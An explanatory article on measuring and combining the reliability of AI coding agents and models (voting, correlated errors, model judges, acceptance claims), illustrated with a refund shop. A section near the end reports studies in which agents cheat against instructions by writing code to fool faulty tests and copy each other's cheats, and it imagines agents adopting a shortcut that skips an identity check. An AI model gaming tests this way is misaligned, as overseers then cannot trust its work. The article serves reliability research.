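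Ron and colleagues then simulated voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of that improvement comes from one program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Hardly any other program shared its failures outside the common 419, so almost any two partners could outvote it. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173, and voting lowers this only to about 123. Removing it also strengthens the evidence against independence, because the expected number of coincident failures falls to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429.

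The remaining gain is small because voting does little to correct a mistake that more than a third of the programs share. A program drawn at random from the 48 has a 37.5% chance of failing on the common 419 inputs, and a random group of three still has a 31% chance.

The students' programs make an interesting comparison. The figures for failures are averages per million inputs.

| | Students | Coding agents |
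|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Single program, leaving out the worst | 354 | 173 |
| Majority of three, leaving out the worst | 32 | 123 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' individually, but more often in groups. This suggests that the students' mistakes were more varied. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments generated their inputs differently. Knight and Leveson used a distribution that engineers at Boeing considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the whole range. A different mix of inputs could trigger the circle mistake much more or less often.

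The study also used a single specification, and only one program for each combination of model, agent system and language. The specification has been public since the 1980s, and the models may have learned from the same published material about it.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest tasks in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. They discarded the about 41% that failed three basic entry tests.

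They call a program or group reliable on a problem if it passes every test. By this measure, average reliability rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with a majority of three and 91% with a majority of five. (The 88% is an average across problems. If one instead pools all the programs that passed the entry tests, only about 68% were fully correct.)

The researchers also calculated how much reliability would have risen if each program's failures had fallen on the tests at random. Dividing the actual gain by this hypothetical one gives the share of the available benefit that voting achieved:

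| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| From the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Using different models had the largest effect. Changing the prompt had little effect, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the available benefit with three programs and 69% with five.

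Nogueira and colleagues measured correlation directly by comparing programs in pairs. If failures overlapped only by chance, a program that fails F₁ of T tests and another that fails F₂ would share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests would share an average of 0.9 failures. The observed overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above the level expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 3.39 above it on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

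Part of that increase arises because there were about twice as many edge-case tests per problem, and the same correlation produces a higher score when there are more tests. Converted to ordinary correlation coefficients, the two scores are roughly 0.7 and 0.8, so the correlation was higher on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the scores.

A bigger problem is that the baseline treats all tests for a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even programs with no connection fail together when some inputs are harder than others. In the example with 10% hard inputs, voting lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3.7%, whereas independence would lower it to 0.73%. Voting therefore achieves 31% of the reduction that independence would give, less than the 43% in this study, and the shortfall in the example comes entirely from differences in difficulty. Nogueira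 and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and analyse ordinary and edge-case tests separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group.

The 43% therefore doesn't show that language models make more similar errors than people do. Comparing groups of programs from one model with groups from several is more informative, because both kinds were run on the same tests. Programs from one model shared more failures than difficulty alone would explain, which is a good reason to use more than one model for the three versions.

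The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. On another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they counted step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault.

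### Whether voting is worth it

Ron and colleagues describe their results as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of the independence the method needs.

Their findings are closer than that suggests, since both reject the assumption that failures are independent and find that voting helps on average. They differ mainly in what they compare the group with. Ron and colleagues compare an average group with an average single program, and one terrible program lowers the single-program average. Nogueira and colleagues compare the group with the result expected if failures were independent, and also with the best single model. Their strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% reliability, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

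The other data set contains a similar result. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests handled the million inputs without a failure, so no group could do better than any one of them. This favours testing several programs and keeping the best. But the best program is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand, and the shop would need a trusted way to check the answers. Without one, voting protects the shop against accidentally choosing a very bad program. The models in both studies are well behind the best current ones, so neither study shows how often newer models make the same mistakes.

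For the refund calculation, comparing the programs before deployment is probably more useful than voting among them afterwards. Suppose the shop draws three of the 48 interceptor programs at random and at least one of them fails on the common 419 inputs. In 59% of such groups, only one program has the fault, so voting gives the right answer. But in 94%, at least one program is right and at least one is wrong, so a developer could notice the disagreement, work out the correct answer and repair the faulty programs. The tests would have to include one of those inputs, and about 7,150 random inputs would give a 95% chance of that. Running them would take little human effort because a person would need to check only the disagreements.

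### Ambiguous specifications

Neither voting nor comparison helps if every program misreads the specification in the same way. Suppose the shop's specification allows returns "within 30 days", and the shop means 30 days from delivery. If all three coding agents count from the date of the order, their programs will agree and refuse refunds that the shop owes. If one agent counts from delivery, the disagreement will show the shop that its wording is unclear.

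Researchers disagree about how many shared failures come from ambiguity in the specification. Knight and Leveson's specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which exposed several unclear points. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from any remaining ambiguity. Ron and colleagues used the same specification and attribute most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in it.

That attribution seems too broad. The circle condition is difficult but clear, and the programs used the wrong geometry. Another condition was ambiguous because it involved an angle that a program could measure on either side. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's comparison function ignores very small differences, so the two methods sometimes gave different results close to a limit. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the trusted program used the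 other, so the experiment recorded these differences as failures, although the specification did not say which method to use.

The contest problems help separate the two causes. Nogueira and colleagues chose them for their precise specifications and removed six that allowed more than one valid answer. The programs still failed together, so failures can be correlated even without ambiguity. Real specifications are usually less precise, which would probably increase the correlation.

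Keeping teams apart can make misunderstandings more likely. According to Littlewood and colleagues' review, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use separately written software on the A320, but regulators did not rely on it when they certified the aircraft.

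### Estimating the failure rate of a group

Littlewood and colleagues warn that two programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs do not make a system that fails once in a million, and that the assessor has to measure the whole system. If the refund shop wants to claim that its three programs together fail on less than 0.0075% of calculations, it still needs to test them together about 40,000 times without a failure.

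## Correlated errors when several models answer or check each other

The refund shop can compare stored programs before deploying them and repair the ones that disagree, but it can't do this with models that make a fresh decision on every request. It could still have three agents decide each request and follow the majority, or have a second model check each decision before any money moves. How much either arrangement helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same request.

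### Measuring how alike two models' errors are

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 20 wrong. Their errors could overlap in many ways, including these three:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that both get wrong | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement when both err | 75% | 0% | 100% |
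| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity (CAPA) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

*Agreement when both err* is the share of joint errors on which the models give the same wrong answer. It does not measure how often they err together. Pair C scores 100%, although its models err together only four times, the number expected by chance (20% of 20%).

*Error correlation* is the ordinary correlation between two agents' lists of scores, where each answer scores 1 if wrong and 0 if right. It doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were, so pairs A and B get the same score. The difference would matter to the shop, because only agents that propose the same wrong amount can outvote those that propose the right one.

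Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. For pair A it is 0.81, because both are right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. If the models report a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of the final answers.

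The expected agreement is calculated as if every question were equally hard and every wrong option equally tempting. A question that leads every model to the same wrong answer therefore raises CAPA even for unrelated models, for the same reason that Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs failed together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure whose baseline accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. The measure is calculated by running each model several times and dividing the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong.

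None of these pairwise figures determines how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose three judges each give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10 of 100 tasks, and each pair of judges shares 4 errors. The error correlation is then 0.33 for every pair. If all three judges share the same 4 errors, the majority is wrong on 4 tasks. If each pair shares a different 4, the majority is wrong on 12, more than any judge alone.

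A *Gaussian copula* fills this gap with an assumption. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one for true-or-false questions. Model j gets a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is a factor that all the models share, such as how easy the question is, and ξ_j is particular to the model. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which the assessor sets to match its known error rate, ε. If all models have the same ε and ρ, then adding more of them can never push the error of the combined answer below:

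Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model has an error rate of 5%, the floor is 0.01% when ρ is 0.2, 1% when ρ is 0.5 and 3.3% when ρ is 0.8.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is easily confused with the correlation between errors. With 5% error rates, a ρ of 0.5 produces an error correlation of about 0.2. An assessor who measured 0.2 and used it as ρ would expect a floor of 0.01% instead of 1%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

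Even with the right ρ, the copula can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The copula predicted 2.1%, or 2.3% when Chen fitted a separate correlation for each pair of models. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so even its lower end is above both predictions. Some problems seem to be hard for every model in a way that pairwise data don't show. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, such as by voting, will fail when all of those answers are wrong.

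### More accurate models err more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés suited 30 jobs.

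When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although there is no publicly known link between them.

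Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy was a stronger predictor of agreement on Helm. Their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, whereas being from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

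Goel and colleagues also found, using CAPA, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Part of this may come from the questions, because improving models stop missing the easy ones and their remaining errors fall on the most misleading ones. Errors in the answer key have the same effect, because two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

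Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tried to separate the effect of difficulty from other causes of correlated errors. They had models judge which of two responses was better. Errors by leading models had an average correlation of about 0.47, which stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for how hard each pair was for small open models. This suggests that something besides difficulty contributes to the correlation, although a pair that is hard for a small model is not always hard for a large one.

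The correlation shows little sign of falling. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement between models rose from 0.056 for pairs released in 2024 to 0.178 for pairs released in 2026. The newer models in that sample also tended to be larger and were more often closed, so release date may not be the cause. The models' agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate.

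The one contrary result is weak. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the commonsense questions that 12 models failed and found the most overlap among weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. But its measure divides the number of questions both models failed by the number that at least one failed, without adjusting for chance. If two models failed independently, their overlap would be 67% when each fails 80% of the questions, but only 5% when each fails 10%. Weaker models would therefore show more overlap even if their errors were independent.

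### What a vote among models achieves

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by lawyers and law students. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

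Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote did not improve on the best model, but it scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average accuracy of 74.6%. A vote among independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. A few questions were also unfair, some because they relied on a document the models had not received, and such questions would make any group of models fail together.

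Correlated errors also limit how much averaging improves numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 *Fermi problems*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to measure. They expressed each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on the question and the variation between its runs. Averaging many runs of a model removes only the variation.

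That variation was small. A typical model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance, so 30 answers from one model held as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced the error by 1.7%. If the runs had also been unbiased on each question, they would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Different models were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their average errors had a correlation of 0.83, although a few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated this figure. Measures less sensitive to extremes gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 remained after removing that trend. The 15 models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to leading models. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation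 of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

The shop might use a panel of model judges, a common form of voting, to decide which of its agent's runs failed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.39. The formula for the effective sample size of repeated runs also applies to judges, and gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

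The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated weighting of the votes barely helped. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable readings.

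Hossain and colleagues found that judges were more accurate but their errors were more correlated when the questions were clearer and the models newer. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, with an error correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, and their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

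Correlated judges also distort statistics. If ten judges each assess 100 tasks, their 1,000 verdicts are not independent and provide only 100 tasks' worth of evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of response sets. In up to 28% of the comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each task once.

### Making errors less alike

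Choosing models from different families can reduce the correlation between their errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, compared with 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. But mixing models barely improved accuracy when the panel consisted of equally strong leading models.

Choosing models from different companies is also an unreliable way to avoid shared errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. The largest gain, 10 points, came from a smaller model of the same family that happened to make different errors. The experiment had only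 six arrangements and two judges, but it supports measuring how much models' errors overlap instead of inferring it from which companies made them.

The shop could mix strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in the judging study. Adding five small open judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading judges from different companies. Weak models' mistakes differ from those of strong models partly because weak models make so many. Chen found that when models were equally good, groups with less correlated errors did better, but combining models still rarely beat the best single model.

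Having models write in different formal languages may make them slightly less likely to share errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming problems into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if both were in the same language, and 21.9% of the time if they were in two deliberately different languages. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

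Voting can work better on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that wrong answers may scatter so widely that the right one gets the most votes even when most answers are wrong. For example, if 40% of runs reach the correct refund and the rest produce many different amounts, the correct refund wins. Voting won't help if the agents misread the policy in the same way, because their wrong amounts will then match.

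### What agents do, as well as what they answer

Most of these studies concern single answers. The evidence on agents is thinner, and much of it measures something other than shared failures.

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models used optional tool calls, such as rereading a reservation before cancelling it, on 150 tasks from tau-bench and its successor. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made the same optional choices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6% of cases, while Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 matched Sonnet 4.5 in 81.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that such similarities arise when developers train one model on another's output. Models with similar habits don't necessarily fail on the same tasks, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that two agents fail independently just because different companies made them.

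Coding agents give more direct evidence. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared two agent frameworks, both running Qwen3.5 models, on 7,102 repair tasks. One solved 47% and the other 33%, but tasks that were easy for one tended to be easy for the other (rank correlation 0.67). Much of the shared difficulty therefore remains when the framework changes. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), every model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, failed all four attempts at the same 38 of 69 long programming tasks. Picking the best attempt from all the models would therefore still have left 55% of the tasks unsolved.

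*The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that different models' scores on some open-ended optimisation tasks had correlations close to zero, or as low as −0.45. This seems more encouraging, but the correlations are across repeated attempts at the same task, so they leave out the differences in difficulty between tasks that make agents fail together.

According to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), different models can still fail together if they rely on the same documents, measurements or tools. For example, if the shop's order system shows the wrong delivery date, three agents from three companies will all refuse the refund.

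### A model of the whole voting system

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, calculate the failure probability of a complete system with three agents and a *voter*, which is the code that combines their answers. The system fails if the voter fails, or if the voter works but too many agents are wrong:

system failure = v + (1 − v) × J

Here v is the voter's failure probability and J is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail on the same task. Adding agents can lower J but cannot bring the system's failure rate below v.

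To calculate J, the assessor chooses a *shared-cause fraction*, γ, between 0 and 1. This is the share of the best agent's failures that come from a cause affecting all three agents. If the best agent's failure probability is p_best, the probability of a shared failure is c = γ × p_best. The remaining failures of each agent, with probability (p − c) / (1 − c), count as independent. Then:

J = c + (1 − c) × (probability that at least two of the remaining parts fail)

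Suppose a shop takes a majority vote among three agents that fail on 1%, 2% and 4% of tasks. If their failures are independent, the probability J that at least two fail on the same task is 0.14%. If half of the best agent's failures have a cause that makes all three agents fail, J rises to 0.58%. A voter that fails on 0.1% of tasks raises the system's failure rate to 0.68%. With a voter that fails on 1% of tasks, the rate is 1.6%, so the shop would do better to use its best agent alone.

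Tunctürk and colleagues applied this to a system that reads a chemical's official safety page and lists its hazard statements. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. The researchers used HIP-LLM to turn each model's results into a range of failure probabilities, then combined the ranges, assuming that γ was 0 and v was 0.1%. They also assumed that 80% of requests would concern substances with more than one hazard statement. The last column counts each substance once, as a failure if most of its runs failed.

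| | Failed runs | Failure probability, counting every run | Failure probability, counting each substance once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote, predicted | | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Majority vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

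Voting was more reliable than the two weaker models but not clearly more reliable than the best one. If the voter failed on 5% of tasks, the predicted range of failure rates would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The vote's only failure came from the combining rule. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement.

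Nine substances are far too few for estimating a failure rate. The researchers chose them for convenience, and ten runs on one substance are not ten independent trials. As a result, the ranges for the vote and GPT-5-mini in the last column overlap too much to tell which is more reliable. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, not sampling error. The predicted and measured figures come from the same runs, so their rough agreement is a check on the method's consistency, not a successful forecast.

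The result also depended heavily on luck. All seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen's 30 were on three others. If Gemini had instead failed on one of Qwen's three substances, the vote would have failed about seven more times. Changing γ would hardly have revealed this risk, because γ applies only to failures of the best agent, and GPT-5-mini had none. Raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the top of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. For a system with one strong model and two weak ones, the assessor also needs to measure how often the weak ones fail together.

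### When one model checks another

A second model can also reduce failures by checking the agent's work instead of voting. The shop could have this checker review each refund decision and send doubtful ones to staff. The only failures that still reach customers are the agent's errors that the checker misses, so the checker's miss rate matters only on tasks where the agent has erred.

Suppose the agent fails on 500 of 100,000 tasks. To test a checker, the shop writes 110 wrong decisions, of which 100 are slips, such as a mistyped amount, and 10 are misreadings of the refund policy. The checker misses 5 of the slips and 6 of the misreadings, or 10% overall. The shop therefore expects 50 of the 500 failures to get past the checker.

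But the agent rarely mistypes an amount. Of its 500 failures, 200 are slips and 300 are misreadings of the policy, which the checker tends to misread as well:

| Kind of failure | Failures in 100,000 tasks | Checker's miss rate | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Misread policy | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| All | 500 | 38% | 190 |

The failure rate after checking is 0.19%, almost four times the expected 0.05%. Ghanem proposes measuring this directly with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which divides the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker misses both kinds of error at the same rate. Here the ratio is 38% / 10%, or 3.8. The same caution applies to the sensitivity used to correct a judge's observed failure rate.

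Models seem to be lenient towards errors like their own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). Every judge gave higher marks to models with more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

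A better agent can also be harder to check. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and checkers catch these easily. If the shop upgrades its agent, the remaining failures may be the ones its checker is worst at finding. The shop would then have to remeasure the checker's miss rate, even though the checker hadn't changed.

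This takes a lot of work when the agent is reliable. At a failure rate of 0.5%, people would have to review about 10,000 random tasks to find 50 real failures, which is ten months of the shop's requests. Checks written in ordinary code are easier to assess for the errors they cover. For example, a rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment is not affected by a model's misreadings, though it would still pass a refund of the right amount to the wrong customer. Ghanem recommends conventional analysis tools and formal proofs for the faults they can detect.

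### Failures that spread from agent to agent

In the cases discussed so far, models fail together because they are alike or because the task is hard. Agents that see each other's work can also fail together because one copies another's mistake.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to fool the test.

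When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Agents may have learned from the record both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it.

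Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after its cheating first had an effect, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

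These rates come from an unusual situation, in which the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and a faulty test left honest agents with no way to pass. The cheating did not always continue, since no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

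*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides further evidence of copying. Small models that had learned to cheat during training passed the behaviour to stronger models through code and shared memory. Code review reduced the number of cheats in the final work, but some reviewing agents also rejected genuine solutions.

Copying makes tests of a single agent misleading and also causes failures to come in bursts. Suppose the refund shop runs many agents that share notes. In one month out of twenty, an agent records a shortcut that skips the identity check, the others adopt it, and 20% of that month's 1,000 tasks fail. No tasks fail in the other months. The long-run failure rate is 1%, but a one-month test has a 95% chance of finding no failures, and the usual formula would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%.

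The shop can prevent this by denying agents access to each other's notes. If the agents need to share notes, the shop has to test the whole group over many separate periods and clear the notes before each one. Each period then counts as a single trial, however many tasks the agents complete in it.

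## What a reliability claim for an agent product can rest on

After the refund shop tests its agent, it still has to state what reliability claims the tests support, in terms that a buyer, insurer or regulator could check.

### What a complete claim names

Zhao gives a template for accepting a service that answers questions about disputed bills. The company should accept a given version, for customers with a given operational profile, only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The acceptance lasts for a stated period and ends early if the service or its use changes too much.

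The claim includes the profile because the same service can have a different failure rate with other customers. The version covers the prompt, filters, permissions and routing as well as the model. The unit is one conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a handover, the customer's departure or a length limit. Severe failures include materially wrong advice and the disclosure of private account details. Zhao would give separate version numbers to the scoring rules and the judge, because a stricter judge can raise the measured failure rate even if the service hasn't changed.

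Using the upper limit prevents a service from passing because it was tested too little. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the service, although its true failure rate may well be below the 2.5% threshold. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, the service would pass after about 1,400 conversations.

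Unlike Zhao's billing assistant, the refund agent can make payments, so its reliability claim also has to list its tools and what they let it do.

### The refund agent's claim, worked through

The shop might write:

> On requests like those of the past four months, version 7 of the refund agent makes a serious error less than 1% of the time (95% confidence). A serious error is a wrong payment, a wrong refusal or a promised payment that is never made. The claim is valid for three months. It expires early if the model, prompt, tools or refund policy changes, or if gift-card orders exceed 3% of requests.

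To support this, the shop replays all 4,000 requests from those four months, once each, in a copy of its order and payment systems with a simulated customer. Eighty of the requests involve gift cards. Scripts and a model judge check every outcome, and people review the flagged ones and confirm 18 serious errors, 8 of them on gift-card orders. The observed failure rate is 0.45%, with an upper 95% limit of 0.67%.

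The checks caught 54 (90%) of the 60 real failures that staff collected while developing the agent. Dividing by 0.9 to account for missed failures raises the estimate to 0.50% and the limit to 0.74%. Allowing for the small sample of 60 moves the limit by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Some of the requests are also related, such as complaints about one faulty product. If the requests come in groups of five and the correlation between failures within a group is 0.1, the effective sample size is 4,000 / 1.4, or about 2,860, and the limit rises to 0.80%.

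With 1,000 requests a month, the shop should expect about five serious errors a month, or eight at the upper limit. Even if the long-run average is eight, chance alone will produce 12 or more in about one month out of nine.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Upper 95% limit | Errors a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 8 |
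| Half as many test requests, with the same error rate | 0.96% | 10 |
| Correlation within groups of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0.99% | 10 |
| Checks catch 62% of errors instead of 90% | 1.16% | 12 |
| Gift-card orders are 8% of requests instead of 2% | 2.1% | 21 |

The profile matters most in this example because gift-card orders again account for a large share of the errors. If gift-card orders rise to 3% of requests, the limit is 0.99%, so the claim does not cover shares above 3%. The checks matter second most. They could easily be worse than the table assumes, because the 60 failures came from earlier versions of the agent, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

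Doubling the number of tests would do little about either problem. A better forecast of next month's requests and a new estimate of how many errors the shop's checks miss would help more.

### What other evidence can support

Acceptance tests like these are only one kind of evidence, and each kind supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A comparison of agents on the benchmark's tasks | The failure rate on the shop's own requests |
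| Repeated runs of the same tasks | How much the outcome varies on those tasks | How the agent does on other tasks |
| Tests drawn from the operational profile | An upper limit on p for one version and one mix of tasks | Very rare failures, later changes and attackers |
| Supervised pilot | A failure rate under live conditions | Errors that the supervisors miss |
| Field record with known exposure | The rate of the events recorded | Failures that nobody records |
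| Limits built into the design | The most harm the agent can do | How often the agent fails |

In a supervised pilot, the agent proposes each decision and a staff member approves or corrects it before any money moves. The customers and tools are real, which removes the main source of error in OpenAI's replay study. Two months of the pilot would add 2,000 requests, which would lower the limit only from 0.80% to 0.73% if the agent failed at the same rate. The pilot is therefore more useful for checking whether the replay was realistic.

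A pilot measures failures well only if the supervisors notice them. Ghanem points out that someone who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. For a random sample of requests, staff should therefore decide before they see the agent's answer.

### Limiting what a failure can do

The shop might worry that the agent will one day send somebody $50,000. It would need about three million tests without such a payment to show that this happens less than once in a million requests, and that is as many requests as it receives in 250 years. Instead, it can add a few lines of code to the payment tool that block any refund above $200 and any payment that would take the day's total above $3,000. The agent then can't pay out more than $3,000 in a day, whether the cause is a misread policy, a new model or an attacker's message.

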